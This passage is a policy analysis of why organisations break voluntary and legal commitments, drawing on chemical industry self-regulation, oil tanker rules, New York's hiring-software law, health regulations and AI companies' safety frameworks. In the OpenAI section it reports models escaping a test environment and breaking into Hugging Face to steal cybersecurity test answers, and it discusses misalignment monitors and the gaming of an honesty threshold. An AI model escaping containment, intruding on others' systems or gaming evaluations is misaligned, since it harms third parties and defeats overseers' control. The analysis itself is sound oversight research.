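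### Correcting for who joined

Simple averages can also make the programme look more effective than it is. In *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger studied 2,735 plants owned by 1,523 companies from 1988 to 2001. Between 1990 and 2000, toxicity-weighted air pollution per employee fell by an average of 11.8% a year at members' plants and 2.6% a year at the others. But members started out dirtier, and King and Lenox had found that dirty companies tend to improve faster in any case.

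Gamper-Rabindran and Finger used instrumental variables to separate the programme's effect on pollution from the effect of the kind of company that joined. The method requires circumstances that affect whether a company joins but have no direct effect on pollution at the plant under study. In their example, local pressure forces Dow Chemical to clean up a plant in New Jersey, which makes joining Responsible Care cheaper for the whole company. When Dow joins, its plant in Louisiana becomes a member too, but the pressure in New Jersey gives Dow no direct reason to reduce pollution in Louisiana. The researchers use such circumstances to predict membership, then test whether plants pushed into the programme by pressure elsewhere in the company pollute less than comparable plants without that push.

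For companies with several plants, the circumstances included the regulations that applied to the company's other plants, their neighbourhoods and their branches of industry. For the full sample, which included companies with a single plant, the circumstances were three others: whether the company took part the year before, whether it belonged to the trade association before Responsible Care existed, and how many other plants in the same branch took part.

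The method works only if these circumstances have no other connection to the plant's pollution, a condition that fails if cleaner technology spreads from New Jersey to Louisiana. Past membership may also fail this condition, because a company's long-standing character could influence both membership and later emissions. The instruments passed the standard statistical checks, which can reveal bad instruments but cannot prove that the others are good.

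In an ordinary regression, the pollution intensity of members' plants was more than 20% above that of comparable plants. After the correction, the difference was 3 to 5% and statistically indistinguishable from zero. Most of the apparent harm therefore came from adverse selection, as in the second invented example, but the correction did not show that membership reduced pollution. The 95% confidence interval ran from a 2% reduction to a 12% increase, so even the most favourable plausible estimate was small.

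When Gamper-Rabindran and Finger split the years into blocks, members' pollution intensity was 7 to 9% higher in some blocks, enough to cancel at least a year of the average improvement across all plants (6%). These estimates were significant only at the 10% level, which is looser than the usual 5%. The two researchers later enlarged the sample to 3,278 plants and estimated an average rise in pollution of about 16%. The size of any harm evidently depends a good deal on the sample and method, but neither analysis found that the programme cut pollution on average.

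Participation does seem to have helped some of the dirtiest plants, perhaps because they learned from better-run members, but the estimated reduction was statistically significant for only about 1% of participating plants. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger tested only one of the six codes, and plant managers may have put more effort into another, the code on process safety, because it was closer to the cause of the Bhopal disaster.

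### Why one attracted the good and the other the bad

The Fund usually expected a government to have abolished most or all of its restrictions before signing. The chemical association required a company to adopt the codes but did not first check its emissions, and it expelled no company that lagged. This difference probably explains much of the contrast between their members. A demanding entry test keeps out poor performers, who can gain a good reputation with little effort by joining a scheme that has no test and expels nobody.

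*Industry Self-Regulation and Adverse Selection* (Lenox and Nash, 2003) supports this explanation. It compares four trade association programmes in the chemical, textile and paper industries, in a study of more than 4,000 American companies. At least one programme tended to attract dirtier companies, and another attracted cleaner ones. The programmes that avoided adverse selection had a history of expelling members who did not comply. Four programmes are too few to prove that expulsions prevented adverse selection, since the industries also differed in their customers and in the pressure they faced.

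A strict entry test makes membership a reliable sign of good conduct by admitting organisations that need little improvement. Members' compliance will therefore be high, but joining may have little effect on their behaviour. A scheme that admits poor performers has more room to raise compliance, but only if something in the scheme makes them improve. Before 2002, Responsible Care admitted poor performers but had few ways to change their behaviour.

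### Signatories and outsiders in AI

The voluntary AI pledges resemble early Responsible Care more than Article VIII, because companies could sign without showing that they already met the terms. Even so, the signatories were far from a random sample of developers.

Signing cannot explain the 24-point gap between the July and September signatories of the White House commitments, since both groups signed. If selection can produce a gap that large among signatories, it could produce one as large between signatories and companies that did not sign.

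Four of the nine companies in the Future of Life Institute's 2026 index (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta) had accepted the White House commitments, either themselves or through a parent company, and all four outscored the other five. The five might well have scored lower whether or not they had accepted the commitments, because three are Chinese and one is French, so they answer to other governments, and the fifth, xAI, was only founded in 2023. The split is less clear for the Seoul pledge, which Mistral and Z.ai accepted while still finishing in the lower group.

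Some of the Seoul signatories had also done much of what they pledged before they signed. Anthropic, for example, had published its framework eight months earlier. Von Stein found the same pattern among governments that lifted restrictions and then signed. The pledge may have had more influence on companies that had no framework at the time. It probably caused some of the later growth in the number of frameworks, though customers and approaching legislation also pushed companies to adopt them.

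Adverse selection is harder to establish. The six Seoul signatories that published no framework may have wanted mainly to appear beside the industry's leaders, or, just as plausibly, they may have meant to comply but lacked the staff. Distinguishing these explanations would require knowing how careful the companies were before they signed, which nobody measured.

The methods researchers used to study the chemical industry would work poorly for AI companies. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger had thousands of plants to compare, while only a few dozen companies develop frontier models, and most of the leading ones have signed some kind of pledge. They also had emissions data that both members and non-members were required to report, starting before the programme began. AI companies mostly choose what to publish, and the pledges call for more publication, so a signatory may look safer than a non-signatory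 simply because it has described more of what it does.

It is also hard to find a good instrument, meaning something that affects whether a company signs but has no other connection to its safety work. A government invitation makes a company likelier to sign, but it is a poor instrument because governments tend to invite the companies with the most capable models, which also have the most money and the most reason to work on safety. Comparing signatories with other developers can show which ones publish more or score better, but not whether signing caused the difference.

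### What a law for everyone would change

When a law binds every developer, careless companies can no longer stay out, and taking part no longer improves a company's reputation because every company must do so. Legislators can also require the same data from all developers, as US law did for toxic releases.

Even with universal coverage, the law's effect would be hard to measure because there would be no outsiders for comparison. Researchers would have to compare conduct before and after the law, or compare companies just above and just below any size threshold in the law. No national law is truly universal, because developers abroad may fall outside its reach.

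A law may require less of each developer than a voluntary scheme does. A voluntary scheme can set demanding terms for a few willing members, whereas a law must also be acceptable to legislators who hear from the unwilling. Suppose that five of 20 developers would volunteer to give outside experts 30 days with each new model, and the other 15 would give none. A law covering all 20 could pass only if it required five days, and the five volunteers would then do no more than the law required. If each developer released one model, the voluntary scheme would yield 150 days of outside testing and the law would yield 100.

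The law could still be the better choice. If the greatest danger comes from the least careful developers, five days of testing at each of them may prevent more harm than 25 extra days at companies that were already careful. The deeper voluntary scheme may prevent more if the volunteers make the most dangerous models. A legislature can also avoid some of the loss by treating the law as a minimum and leaving companies free to promise more. Penalties may also make it possible to require more than any company would volunteer, because deeper promises need stronger enforcement, as Downs and colleagues argue for treaties.

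Under California's SB 53, a large developer must now have a framework, but it can still choose how much to promise in it. A cautious company with a demanding framework therefore has more ways to breach it than a careless company with a vague one. As a result, ranking companies by compliance could put the careless one first.

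## How wording and freedom of interpretation let obligations lapse

Breaches of a vague rule are hard to prove because people can disagree about what the rule required. If a company promises to test every model for 30 days and stops after ten, anyone who knows the dates can see the breach. If it promises only "adequate" testing, it can claim that ten days were adequate, and under a self-administered obligation the company itself decides what "adequate" means.

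A rule can be vague about when a duty begins, as when a company promises to retest a model after a "material" improvement, or about what the duty requires, as when it promises to reduce a risk "sufficiently". It can also leave the company to decide whether the rule covers a particular product. Stelling and colleagues found that most companies' AI safety frameworks use phrases like "may consider" or "as appropriate" even for major steps such as pausing development.

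### Two rules for oil tankers

MARPOL, an international treaty on pollution from ships, regulates the same behaviour in two different ways, which makes it a good test of how a rule's design affects compliance. After a delivery, tankers used to fill some of their empty cargo tanks with seawater as ballast and wash out the others. The water mixed with oil left on the tank walls, and captains pumped the mixture into the sea before the next port. Mitchell (1995), in *International Regulation of Intentional Discharges of Oil into the Ocean*, puts the residue at about 0.4% of the cargo, or 400 tons a voyage for an average tanker. Tankers together discharged a million tons or more a year, about twice as much as accidents spilled.

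One set of rules limits how much oil a captain may discharge. Within 50 miles of the coast, discharged water must leave no visible trace of oil. Farther out, the limit is 60 litres of oil per mile. The total over a voyage in ballast may not exceed 1/15,000 of the ship's cargo capacity, or about 7 tons instead of 400 for the average tanker.

The other set requires equipment. Depending on its age, a large tanker must have separate ballast tanks, so that the ballast water never touches oil, or a system that washes the cargo tanks with crude oil instead of seawater. Large tankers built after 1982 must have both.

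Mitchell, in *Regime Design Matters* (1994), found far higher compliance with equipment rules for oil tankers than with limits on oil discharges, even though cost and industry support both favored the limits. The separate ballast tanks required by the equipment rules added $5 million to the price of a tanker and $1,500 to the cost of each voyage, with no economic benefit to the owner. Handling oily water carefully to meet the discharge limits could save $17,000 a voyage, because less oil went overboard. Oil companies had promoted the discharge limits, while most shipping states had objected to the equipment rules.

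Sixty litres per mile is a precise figure, so vague wording cannot explain why captains ignored the limits. The problem was that hardly anyone except the crew could tell whether a ship had complied. Observers in a surveillance aircraft might spot a slick, but they could hardly measure litres per mile. Only the state where the ship was registered could prosecute a violation of the per-mile limit. Inspectors in oil-exporting countries could infer a breach of the total limit from an arriving tanker's suspiciously clean tanks, but only if those countries chose to inspect.

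By contrast, an inspector in any port can check whether a ship has ballast tanks, and the port state can detain a ship that lacks them. Much of the checking also takes place before the ship first sails. To break the rule, a tanker owner would need the cooperation of the shipyard that builds the ship, the classification society (a private body that certifies a ship's construction) that approves it and the insurer that covers it. Mitchell credits the equipment rules' success to visibility, credible penalties and existing institutions, which together prevented violations instead of merely deterring them.

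Both sets of rules applied to the same countries over the same period, so a selection effect is unlikely to explain the difference. But the equipment rules differed from the limits in several ways, including the power to detain ships, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of easier checking. It does show that a precise numerical limit is of little use if only the organisation it binds can observe the quantity it limits.

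### New York's law on hiring software

New York City's Local Law 144, in force since July 2023, leaves employers to judge whether it covers them. An employer that uses certain software to screen applicants must commission an independent audit every year for bias by race and gender, publish the results, and tell applicants about the software. For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 student investigators searched the websites of 391 employers in the autumn of 2023, spending up to half an hour on each. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to applicants, and only 11 employers had published both.

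The other employers may not have broken the law. It covers software only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other factor, or lets it overrule other conclusions, including a person's. Two employers can therefore use identical software while only one has to commission an audit, depending on how each describes its hiring process. An employer without a published audit may use no such software, may have decided that its software is exempt, or may be hiding a bad result. The study calls this "null compliance" because outsiders could confirm that some employers had complied but could not establish that any had failed to.

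Of the 26 employers that answered a follow-up inquiry, 23 said the law did not apply to them. Another employer published an audit but argued in a long disclaimer that its software was not covered.

Employers also seem to have published results selectively. The audits compare how often the software selects members of different groups, and by a convention in American employment law, a ratio below 0.8 suggests possible discrimination. Only nine of the 386 published ratios were below 0.8. Yet in a companion study, auditors said that many tools on the market score below 0.8 and that some clients paid for an audit and then declined to publish it. Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio, but a poor published result could help someone sue for discrimination. A lawsuit can cost an employer far more than the law's fines of $500 to $1,500 per violation per day, so an employer with a poor audit result has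 good reason to decide that it is exempt.

The sample was mostly employers that hire Cornell University graduates, and the students could not see notices that employers sent only to applicants. The law was also new at the time. But published audits were still scarce a year later. By early November 2024, Gerchick et al. (2025) had found 44 reports in a search for every public audit.

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller published an audit that found New York City's enforcement of its AI hiring law "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The city department in charge relied on complaints and received two in two years. A software vendor's article, *NYC Local Law 144 Enforcement Is Ramping Up in 2026*, reports that only three of the auditors' 12 test calls to the city reached the right place. It also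 reports that the department examined 32 companies and flagged one problem, while the state auditors flagged at least 17.

Employers' discretion was therefore only part of the problem, since the state auditors found much more under the same law. But the city had particular trouble detecting violations by employers that neither disclosed their use of AI nor published an audit, and the freedom to decide matters most for those employers. DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* reports that the department has accepted most of the Comptroller's recommendations.

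### OpenAI's safeguards for GPT-5.3-Codex

GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model released in February 2026, was the first model OpenAI treated as "High" in cybersecurity. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* requires such models to have safeguards "meeting High standard against misalignment" before "large-scale internal deployment". These safeguards are meant to protect against a model that works against its developers' intentions while the company's employees use it.

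OpenAI did not claim to have met this standard. Its *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) explained that the company monitored internal use of the model only after the fact, which was not adequate for a formal report on safeguards against internal risks. But it added that OpenAI had "recently realized" its framework was "ambiguous". The company said it had intended to require the safeguards only for models that combine High cyber ability with long-range autonomy, the ability to carry out a long series of actions without human direction. OpenAI had no evidence that GPT-5.3-Codex had such autonomy.

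The Midas Project, a watchdog group that tracks AI companies' safety promises, accused OpenAI of violating its own safety framework and therefore California's SB 53. OpenAI replied that it was confident it had complied with the law (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*). The two sides largely agreed on what OpenAI had done, so the dispute was mainly about what it had promised. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, wrote that the framework did not look ambiguous to him.

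The framework's text gives OpenAI's reading some support. The column next to the disputed requirement describes the danger as arising "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, and a separate table lists a report on misalignment safeguards as a potential response when a model has both long-range autonomy and a High capability. At least one outsider noticed the problem long before OpenAI had anything to gain from it. In April 2025, the blog post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* observed that the safeguards might apply only to models with long-range autonomy, and called the text unclear. The post is otherwise harshly critical of OpenAI, so it was probably not written to defend the company.

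Other details support the critics' reading. The requirement itself contains no condition about autonomy. If OpenAI's reading is right, the requirement adds little, because the separate table already covers models that are both autonomous and highly capable.

OpenAI's inconsistent handling of uncertainty about the model's abilities is more troubling. It treated GPT-5.3-Codex as High in cybersecurity because it could not rule out that the model had reached that level. But it waived the safeguards because it had no evidence that the model was capable of long-range autonomy, even though it acknowledged in the system card that it had no robust test for this ability and relied on substitutes.

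The system card reports mixed results. An American government institute found that the model kept making progress on difficult cyber tasks over tens of hours, but the model solved none of the problems in an outside test of multi-stage cyber operations. OpenAI may well have been right about the model, but it announced the narrower reading in the same document that introduced the model, when the broader reading would have required safeguards that OpenAI did not have.

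Even if both sides had agreed that the safeguards were due, they could still have disagreed about whether a given set was good enough. As the April 2025 post points out, the "High standard" requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk, without defining how much is sufficient. *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation practices* (Coggins, Saeri and colleagues, 2025) goes further, as its title states.

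In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that two of its models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased one, had escaped from an internal test environment. They then broke into Hugging Face, another AI company, to steal the answers to a cybersecurity test. The models reportedly operated on their own for days, which makes it hard to argue that they lacked long-range autonomy. Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, asked where the safeguards were now.

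The break-in also started a dispute about whether the models had reached the next level, "Critical" in cybersecurity. Under the framework, OpenAI must halt further development of a model that reaches this level until it has specified adequate safeguards. A model can reach it by finding and exploiting previously unknown flaws "of all severity levels" in many well-protected systems. Nolan (2026), in *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has ...*, quotes several experts who thought the models had crossed the threshold. Johnston agreed that, on a plain reading, they had, but conceded that "of all severity levels" left room for doubt, because the flaws in this case might not have been severe enough.

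A model can also reach the Critical level if, given only a general goal, it devises and carries out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target. This test doesn't use the phrase about severity, but it also doesn't specify how new the attack must be. OpenAI did not tell Nolan whether the models had reached the threshold, and promised a technical report after a review with outside advisers. The following month, eWeek described OpenAI's models as reaching the threshold.

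### Google's update and xAI's limit

The Midas Project has made similar accusations against Google and xAI. Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* contains the project's account of both cases, including the companies' replies.

Google's framework calls for new evaluations when an update brings "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance". On 12 February 2026, Google updated Deep Think, a mode of its Gemini 3 model, which then scored 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. The Midas Project asked whether Google had published new risk evaluations. A spokesperson replied that the existing evaluations applied because Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro, and later added that Google had "conducted additional safety evaluations" that confirmed Deep Think was safe. A week after the update,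 Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with a separate model card. Gallagher infers that Deep Think had already been running on this new model.

Nearly tripling a score is a material increase in performance by any ordinary meaning. But Google could reasonably argue that the clause concerns performance relevant to severe risks, and that solving abstract puzzles is little evidence that a model can help with a cyberattack or a biological weapon. The passage Gallagher quotes requires Google only to evaluate the model, not to publish the results. If Google did the additional testing before the launch, it may have kept this promise without outsiders being able to tell. The timing of the next release makes the Midas Project's suspicion plausible, but does not prove which model users had.

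According to Gallagher, xAI's August 2025 framework ruled out deploying any model that lies more than 50% of the time on MASK, a test of honesty. One week later, the company released Grok Code Fast 1, which scored 71.9%. xAI justified the release by saying that the limit did not apply because the model was designed for coding.

This defence has some merit, because a test of honest answers may be a poor measure of a model that mostly writes code. Gallagher replies that the danger of losing control may be greater with coding models, since they often act on their own. Both arguments concern what a sensible limit would cover, but whether xAI broke its promise depends on which models its framework does cover. Gallagher quotes no exemption for coding models. If the framework contains none, this is the clearest breach of the three, because the limit is a specific number. But a precise limit does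 little good if the company can decide after a bad result that the limit does not apply.

### A clause that an outsider could check

OpenAI's disputed requirement leaves open whether autonomy matters, how large a "large-scale" deployment is, and what counts as meeting the standard. A version that settles these questions might read:

> Once OpenAI treats a model as High in cybersecurity, no more than 50 employees may use it until an automated monitor checks each action before the model carries it out. A named outside tester must first have the model attempt 200 forbidden actions, and the monitor must stop at least 190. OpenAI will publish the tester's signed results before wider use begins. These duties apply whether or not the model has shown long-range autonomy.

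The numbers are only illustrative, but an outsider could check most of this. OpenAI announces which models it treats as High, and anyone could compare the dates of the tester's results and the model's release. As with ballast tanks, the check comes before the risky activity. The limit of 50 employees is weaker because it depends on records only OpenAI holds.

The narrower rule that OpenAI says it intended could be just as clear if the last sentence exempted any model that fails a named test of long-range autonomy, with the pass mark set in advance. Either version would have prevented the February dispute.

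Neither would stop OpenAI from avoiding the whole clause by declining to treat a model as High. The more burdensome a classification is for a company, the more reason its staff have to find that a model does not meet it. Gallagher reports that Holden Karnofsky, who helped design Anthropic's original framework, said it had created "an enormous amount of pressure" to declare that models lacked the relevant abilities. He did not believe that Anthropic had made unreasonable judgements as a result.

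### The case for flexible wording

Precise rules can quickly become outdated. OpenAI introduced a new test of cyber operations in April 2025, replaced a set of hacking challenges that July, and kept adding harder scenarios in later releases. It warned that even excellent results on all its cyber tests did not prove that a model had reached the High level. If its framework had named the tests and pass marks of April 2025, the company would soon have had to choose between following outdated rules and rewriting them. Dean Ball, a writer on AI policy whom Gallagher cites, considers SB 53's open wording a strength. He argues that the technology changes too fast for policymakers to define the best standards, and that technologists should take the lead.

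A fixed number also gives people something to aim for. After Grok Code Fast 1, xAI released Grok 4.1 Thinking with a score of 49%, just under its own limit. The company may have made the model more honest, or it may have just worked on the score until it was low enough. We can't tell which from the score alone. Almost every ratio in the published hiring audits is above 0.8, which raises a similar question.

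Precise wording doesn't guarantee an ambitious commitment either. A company that writes its own limit can choose one it expects to meet. xAI's limit, for example, would allow a model to lie in almost half of its answers on the test. Downs and colleagues made the same point about treaties. Demanding precise language could also weaken a framework if the company replaces a broad duty to prevent severe harm with a short list of tests it already passes.

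Rigid rules can also be wasteful. The treaty required tanker owners to buy separate ballast tanks even if their crews could have kept the sea as clean at a lower cost by working carefully. The extra expense was arguably justified because nobody could verify that crews were careful. A company that wants discretion over its safeguards has a stronger case if outsiders can check the results.

These are good reasons not to fix every test and number in advance, but they are not reasons to let the company alone decide what its words mean. The FDA's standard for medical devices, safety and efficacy, is hardly more precise than "sufficiently minimize", but it constrains manufacturers because the agency decides whether they have met it.

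Without an outside judge, a company can at least settle what its rules mean before it knows which reading will suit it. The Midas Project argued that OpenAI should have clarified any unclear wording before it released GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI could still have chosen the narrower rule, but critics could have objected while there was still time to add the safeguards.

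## Lack of capacity and authority inside the organisation

An organisation may make a clear and sincere safety promise and still break it because it lacks money, skilled staff, a working method or authority. For example, a company may promise that an automated monitor will check every action of a dangerous model, and that a tester will try out the monitor before release. The company may lack money, if the monitor needs computing power that it has already sold to customers. It may lack skilled staff, if the only two people who can run the trial are still busy with the previous model on release day. It may lack a working method, because nobody yet knows how to build a monitor that reliably recognises a forbidden action. Or the people responsible may lack authority, if the monitor fails the trial and the manager in charge of the launch never hears about it or can go ahead anyway.

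Nobody in these cases signed intending to cheat, and a fine alone would not supply a missing method or a trained tester. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Navigating AI Compliance, Part 1* sorts 11 past failures, in fields from nuclear power to finance, into three groups. In some, executives were not committed to compliance or gave nobody the power to achieve it. In others, the organisation had a policy but its procedures and training did not match it. In the rest, an employee or an automated system failed to follow a sound procedure. These failures need different remedies, since money can pay for better training but cannot give compliance staff power that executives withhold. Eleven selected cases are not enough to show which kind of failure is most common.

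### A legal duty without the means

The International Health Regulations (2005), a binding agreement among 196 countries, require each government to build core capacities for detecting and containing outbreaks, such as disease surveillance, laboratories, trained staff, and emergency plans at ports and airports. The duty is largely self-administered, because each government builds its own capacities and reports on them every year. From 2010, governments reported through a self-assessment questionnaire from the World Health Organization (WHO). The regulations set no penalty for falling short and came with no dedicated fund.

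Governments had until June 2012 to build the capacities. Most missed the deadline, and extensions followed to 2014 and then to 2016.

In 2015, while Ebola threatened to spread from West Africa, the WHO's regional offices sent teams to see whether other countries were ready. *Joint External Evaluation*, an account of how the WHO's outside assessments developed, gives results for the eastern Mediterranean. Of the countries assessed there, 84% had reported on a questionnaire that they had emergency plans for their ports and other points of entry, but the teams found such plans in only 30%. All had reported a committee linking the relevant ministries, but the teams found one in only 25%. Some of the difference may come from the questions, since the teams' checklist was for Ebola, while the questionnaire covered health threats in general. A government with an old, general plan for its ports could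 honestly have reported one.

In 2016 the WHO began offering voluntary Joint External Evaluations, in which domestic and foreign experts score a country together and publish the result. *Analysis of results from the Joint External Evaluation* covers 55 countries and 48 indicators, each scored from 1 to 5, where 4 means the country has demonstrated the capacity. The median score was below 4 on 43 of the indicators. It was 1 on the weakest indicator, which concerned resistance to antibiotics and similar drugs, and 2 on responding to biosecurity threats. These evaluations took place at least four years after the original deadline.

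Bishowkarma, Bell and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating global public health security preparedness capacity*, compared the two kinds of score in 108 cases, from 93 countries, where a government had assessed itself and received an external evaluation in the same year. They matched the indicators that measured the same thing and converted both scores to a scale of 100. In 2016–17 governments rated themselves 20 points higher than the evaluators did, which equals one level on the five-level scale. By 2022–23 the gap had shrunk to 6 points. The researchers, who work for the WHO, attribute much of the change to clearer definitions and better-aligned questions. But different countries volunteered in different years, so some of the change may reflect which countries took part.

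Governments overrated themselves by about 11 points in both low-income and high-income countries, and by 17 points in lower-middle-income countries. If lack of money were the cause, the gap should have been widest in the poorest countries.

Governments were more candid about staffing than about most other things. According to *Is countries’ transparency associated with gaps between countries’ self and external evaluations*, they gave themselves an average of 63 out of 100 for human resources in 2016, compared with 88 for surveillance. Of the nine indicators that stayed the same throughout, human resources was one of two on which Bishowkarma and colleagues found no significant gap between self and external evaluations in the early years. This candour is some evidence of good faith, since governments that wanted to hide their failures would have had little reason to make an exception for staff.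 It is not proof, because a health ministry may find it useful to admit a shortage when it wants a bigger budget.

Bishowkarma and colleagues report that studies found no clear association between either kind of capacity score and how countries fared against COVID-19. Many countries that ranked high on the Global Health Security Index, which draws on the external evaluations, struggled to control the virus. *Analyzing self-evaluation capacity scores related to infectious disease control* cites a more encouraging study of 2010 to 2016, in which a 10% rise in capacity scores was associated with 14 to 20% fewer disease events that threatened to cross borders.

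Both findings are correlations, and national death rates in a pandemic also depend on the population's age and density and on how carefully a country counts deaths. The two findings are compatible if laboratories and surveillance are enough to contain a small outbreak, while limiting deaths in a pandemic depends more on whether political leaders act on laboratory findings. The scores measured a country's capacity and hardly covered whether anyone would decide to use it.

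### Money that came with the duty

The Montreal Protocol's members also included governments that could not meet their obligations alone. As Chayes and Chayes described, many developing countries could not even gather data on their use of ozone-destroying chemicals. In London in 1990, governments agreed to set up the Multilateral Fund, through which richer members pay the extra costs that the treaty imposes on developing ones. For example, the fund can pay for a refrigerator factory to replace equipment that uses chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs). It also pays for small national ozone offices, whose staff collect the figures, apply for projects and remind other ministries of deadlines. The fund therefore addresses shortages of money, staff and know-how, and gives one office in each government responsibility for the treaty.

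Developing countries had to freeze their consumption of CFCs in 1999, halve it by 2005 and end nearly all of it by 2010. They largely did so, complying far better than governments did with the health regulations.

It is hard to say how much of this the fund caused. Almost every developing country was eligible, so there is no good comparison group of unaided countries. Developing countries also had about ten years longer to comply than rich ones, and by then substitutes were cheaper and widely available. The treaty also restricted trade in the chemicals with countries that stayed out. Ending the use of CFCs is also a much narrower task than building a working public health system. A government can do it by dealing with a limited number of factories and importers, whereas surveillance and laboratories need money and staff every year.

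Russia did not count as a developing country under the Montreal Protocol, so it could not draw on the treaty's fund, and it missed the 1996 deadline for industrial countries to phase out CFCs. It stopped producing them at the end of 2000, after other donors agreed to pay to close its CFC plants. The timing suggests that the money mattered, but the donors paid on condition that the plants closed, and the treaty's members had meanwhile pressed Russia by restricting its exports. Aid that depends on results makes a government more willing to comply as well as more able, so its success does not prove that incapacity was the only problem.

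The evidence suggests only that help raised compliance where the task was specific, the technology existed and somebody checked the result. A grant to an AI company for a test that nobody knows how to design would be much less likely to help.

### Why it helps to name someone responsible

Money and know-how achieve little if nobody in the organisation has the job of using them. The best evidence on this comes from outside the field of safety. In *Best Practices or Best Guesses?*, Kalev, Dobbin and Kelly (2006) studied which efforts by American employers succeeded in bringing more women and black people into management.

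Their data cover 708 private workplaces between 1971 and 2002. American law required larger employers to report the race and sex of their staff to the government every year, by broad job category. The researchers also surveyed each workplace about which of seven diversity practices it had adopted and when. The median workplace supplied 25 years of data, so the researchers could use fixed effects, as King and Lenox did for chemical companies, to compare each workplace with itself before and after it adopted a practice. They controlled for nationwide changes from year to year and for changes in each workplace's size, legal troubles and pool of potential managers.

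The outcome is the odds that a manager belongs to a certain group, meaning the share of managers from the group divided by the share who are not. The statistical model gives a coefficient b for each practice, which translates into a percentage:

change in odds = (e^b − 1) × 100

For black women, the coefficient for setting up a diversity committee was 0.242, a 27% increase in their odds. The table lists the statistically significant changes.

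| Practice | White women | Black women | Black men |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diversity committee | +19% | +27% | +12% |
| Full-time diversity staff | +11% | +13% | +14% |
| Affirmative action plan | +9% | – | +4% |
| Mentoring | – | +24% | – |
| Networking programme | +8% | – | −9% |
| Rating managers on diversity | +6% | – | −8% |
| Diversity training for managers | – | −7% | – |

The first three practices make a person or a group responsible for progress. An affirmative action plan does so because the government told its contractors to assign the plan to an official with authority, resources and access to top management. Only committees and full-time staff were followed by gains for all three groups. Training was followed by no gain for any of them, although 39% of the workplaces had it by 2002, compared with 19% that had a committee and 11% that had full-time staff.

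Kalev and colleagues explain the result as decoupling. When everyone shares responsibility for a goal but nobody has the main responsibility, managers set it aside for the production and financial targets on which their own success depends. Managers return from a workshop to those same targets, whereas a committee keeps meeting and asking what has been done. Consistent with this explanation, training worked better for white women in workplaces that had also made someone responsible for the goal.

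An employer might set up a committee because a new chief executive cares about diversity, and that chief executive might have increased diversity without it. The researchers tested for this in several ways, including allowing for unmeasured events two or three years before adoption and repeating the analysis using only workplaces that adopted the practice at some point. The results held. These checks cannot rule out the effect of a change of leadership in the same year as the committee, but they make it unlikely that the whole pattern comes from employers who were improving anyway.

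The effects were also small in absolute terms. The 27% rise in odds took black women from 1.4% of managers to 1.8%.

### From promotions to safety tests

The explanation applies to safety as well as diversity, because a safety test also competes with revenue targets and is just as easy to put off if it is nobody's main job. An AI company will therefore probably complete more of its promised tests if one person has to schedule them, record the results and chase the late ones. A committee is also cheap, since it needs no new employees.

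Kalev and colleagues' result suggests that a named owner keeps a duty from being forgotten, but not that the owner could stop a launch that the chief executive wants. They recorded whether a workplace had a committee, not whether the committee could overrule a manager. Employers also make promotion decisions all the time, which gives a committee many chances to influence them, and each decision costs the company little. An AI company makes only a few major releases a year, and delaying one can be very expensive. Finally, the employers in the study had to send the government a count of their managers every year. AI companies have no comparable measure of safety that the person responsible could use to judge whether the work is succeeding.

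Most published safety frameworks don't describe an executive whose main job is managing risk. Stelling and colleagues scored twelve companies' frameworks on this criterion, and the median was 0%. Anthropic scored 75%, and G42, Cohere and Microsoft scored 25% for mentioning a related role. Seven of the twelve scored zero on internal audit, and it was often unclear who had the final decision or a veto. Some companies may have these roles without mentioning them in their frameworks, but a company can more easily abolish a role quietly if no published rule mentions it.

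### Money, staff and methods in AI companies

Since its models broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI has published unusually concrete figures on the resources its safeguards require. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) estimates that the company's new monitoring needs about 20% as much computing power as the work it monitors, or roughly 20 extra processors for every 100 running a monitored model. Stricter security for its research systems brought "great cost and delays", and many projects had to wait until engineers had rebuilt their environments. OpenAI has an interest in emphasising these burdens, but they are plausible. They also help to explain why companies scored lower on protecting model weights than on any other White House commitment. Such protection has to cover every system and employee with access to the weights, and customers see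 no benefit from it.

Companies can buy processors faster than they can hire skilled people. The campaign group Not For Private Gain (2026) notes in a September report on OpenAI's governance that the company's head of safety systems announced his departure days before the break-in. By early October David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had also resigned and called the company's culture "broken" (Digital Market Reports, October 2026). OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slows down when necessary. Robinson's view of the culture is one former employee's opinion, but his successor still has to learn how to put the reports together while new models keep arriving.

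When the testing period is short, even a moderate staff shortage can leave required tests undone. If a framework requires eight tests and each takes one specialist 15 working days, the company needs 120 days of specialist work. Six specialists working for the ten days before launch can provide only 60, so half the testing will remain undone. The company could hire six more specialists or delay the launch by ten working days. Hiring takes months, but a delay requires only a decision by someone with the authority to make it. The Future of Life Institute's latest index recorded that OpenAI's outside testing finished late, which suggests that time was short there too.

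Other duties fail for lack of a method. OpenAI acknowledged in February that it had no robust test for long-range autonomy, although its safeguards could depend on the result of one. Stelling and colleagues found that measures against losing control of a model were badly underdeveloped across the frameworks, and that companies typically described open research directions instead of measures. Google DeepMind's framework requires an internal body to accept a safety case before release. But OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and expresses doubt that anyone can yet make them as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power. A company can therefore submit a safety case without anyone being sure that it proves what it is supposed to prove.

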